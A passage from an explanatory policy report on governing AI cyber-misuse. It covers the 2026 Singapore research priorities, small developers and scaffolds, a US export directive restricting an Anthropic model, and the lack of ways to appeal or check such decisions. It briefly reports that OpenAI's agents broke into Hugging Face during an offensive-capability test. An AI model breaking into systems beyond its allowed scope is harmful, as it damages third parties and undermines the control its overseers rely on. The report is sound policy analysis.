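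Secrecy was probably the better choice at first, because publishing the methods would have helped attackers immediately but defenders only after a long migration. But the companies have not announced a date for reconsidering it. In their statement, they mention consulting only the US government, although people in every country use this cryptography.

### Research priorities agreed in Singapore

These decisions all began with a model or a discovery that already existed. A meeting in Singapore in May 2026 addressed the earlier question of which research to do. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped update a list of AI safety research priorities that came from a first meeting in April 2025. They included academics, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, and people from government institutes and civil society groups.

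Their priorities for preventing cyber misuse were:

- better predictions of how attackers might use AI, and harder tests of its offensive abilities
- tools that favour defenders and speed up patching, including in critical infrastructure
- monitoring of groups of AI agents, so that someone can detect and stop coordinated attacks
- tests of what openly released models could do if somebody retrained them to cause harm
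- shared reporting of serious attacks that involve AI

The contributors chose subjects they considered urgent. They also looked for areas of mutual interest, where companies and countries could share much of what they learned without losing much competitive advantage. This helps explain how American and Chinese companies could support the same list. It also makes the list less useful for choosing between projects, because a subject the participants compete on is unlikely to appear, however important it is.

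The list gives no scores for the cyber priorities and doesn't specify how much risk a project may take. Harder tests of offensive ability are themselves offensive research, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of this type. A funder following the list would still have to ask how each laboratory planned to isolate its agents.

The fourth priority reflects how quickly open models catch up with the leading closed ones. The contributors estimated the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. They also gave more prominence than in 2025 to helping society withstand misuse and failures, because recent incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

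### Small firms and universities

Most organisations have neither OpenAI's staff nor a seat at an international meeting. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes how some of them approach the problem. Its main sources include six private roundtables with companies and four with science and engineering faculty, part of a 2022 to 2025 series of events run with the UN's disarmament office. The small and medium-sized companies consulted commonly said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. They also felt much less equipped to deal with them than the large AI developers.

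The evidence comes from a series of conversations, so it can't show what share of small companies think this way. The problem may be worse than the conversations suggest, because companies that agree to discuss international security are probably more interested in it than most.

Small developers matter because the software they build around a model, called a scaffold, can greatly change what the model can do. In one comparison cited by Riegler and colleagues, the same model completed between 20% and 80% of a set of 89 computer tasks, depending on the scaffold. They argue that the duty to assess offensive ability should fall on whoever controls the whole system and can foresee what it will do. In their experiment, that was the scaffold's builder. European law assigns duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems, but none of these categories clearly covers someone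 who builds a scaffold around another company's model. Small developers, who have the least capacity to assess a hacking tool, may therefore have no clear duty to do so.

Boulanin and colleagues found that universities' efforts to teach responsible AI also remained limited. They recommended that senior academics set an example and that students discuss the possible effects of their work in technical classes and through peer review. Teaching can influence which projects a researcher starts, but peer review usually happens after the work is finished, so it mostly affects publication.

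Boulanin and colleagues found that large companies managed risks inconsistently and varied in how well they explained their methods. They concluded that self-governance would not be enough. A company that spends months on safeguards can lose customers to one that doesn't, so governments need to set minimum standards for all companies.

### Who can check or appeal

OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed reasons for their releases, but they chose which evidence to publish and made the final decisions. Outside testers can challenge a company's claims about capability, as the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular have done. A security researcher who needs the restricted functions has less recourse, because neither OpenAI's account of releasing Astra nor Anthropic's account of releasing Fable 5 describes a way to appeal a refusal.

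The June directive was even harder to check. The government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June.

Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but restricted every foreign national. It is also unclear that Anthropic had exported anything, because someone who uses a model online receives its answers, not the model itself. But Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, because answers that help someone build a cyberattack might count as controlled technology.

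An American legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the controls ended, and no court settled the question. Its lawyer complained in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that an agency had been able to shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". She was speaking for her client, but the timing supports part of her complaint, because an 18-day ban can cause harm before a court has time to rule.

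The voluntary review system has not made these decisions much easier to check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised the rules in August without releasing them. According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, large companies had read the rules but most open-source developers had not. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, which models the rules covered and who could see them.

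Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer who knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass. But a small developer can't follow rules it isn't allowed to read. The government could disclose which models the rules cover and how to contest a decision without revealing any test questions.

Since August 2026, European Union law has allowed the EU's AI Office to demand information from the makers of the most capable models, test those models and, if necessary, restrict their availability. In the United States, the AI developer Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

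War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposes that Congress create a body to review models and a separate emergency power to restrict them. Officials would have to explain each restriction in writing, keep it proportionate and end it by a deadline unless they could justify it with independently checked evidence. Courts could review the decision. Judging proportionality requires estimating the harm a restriction causes as well as the harm it prevents. Under this proposal, officials in June would have had to write down which defenders were losing access to Mythos 5 and which repairs might be delayed.
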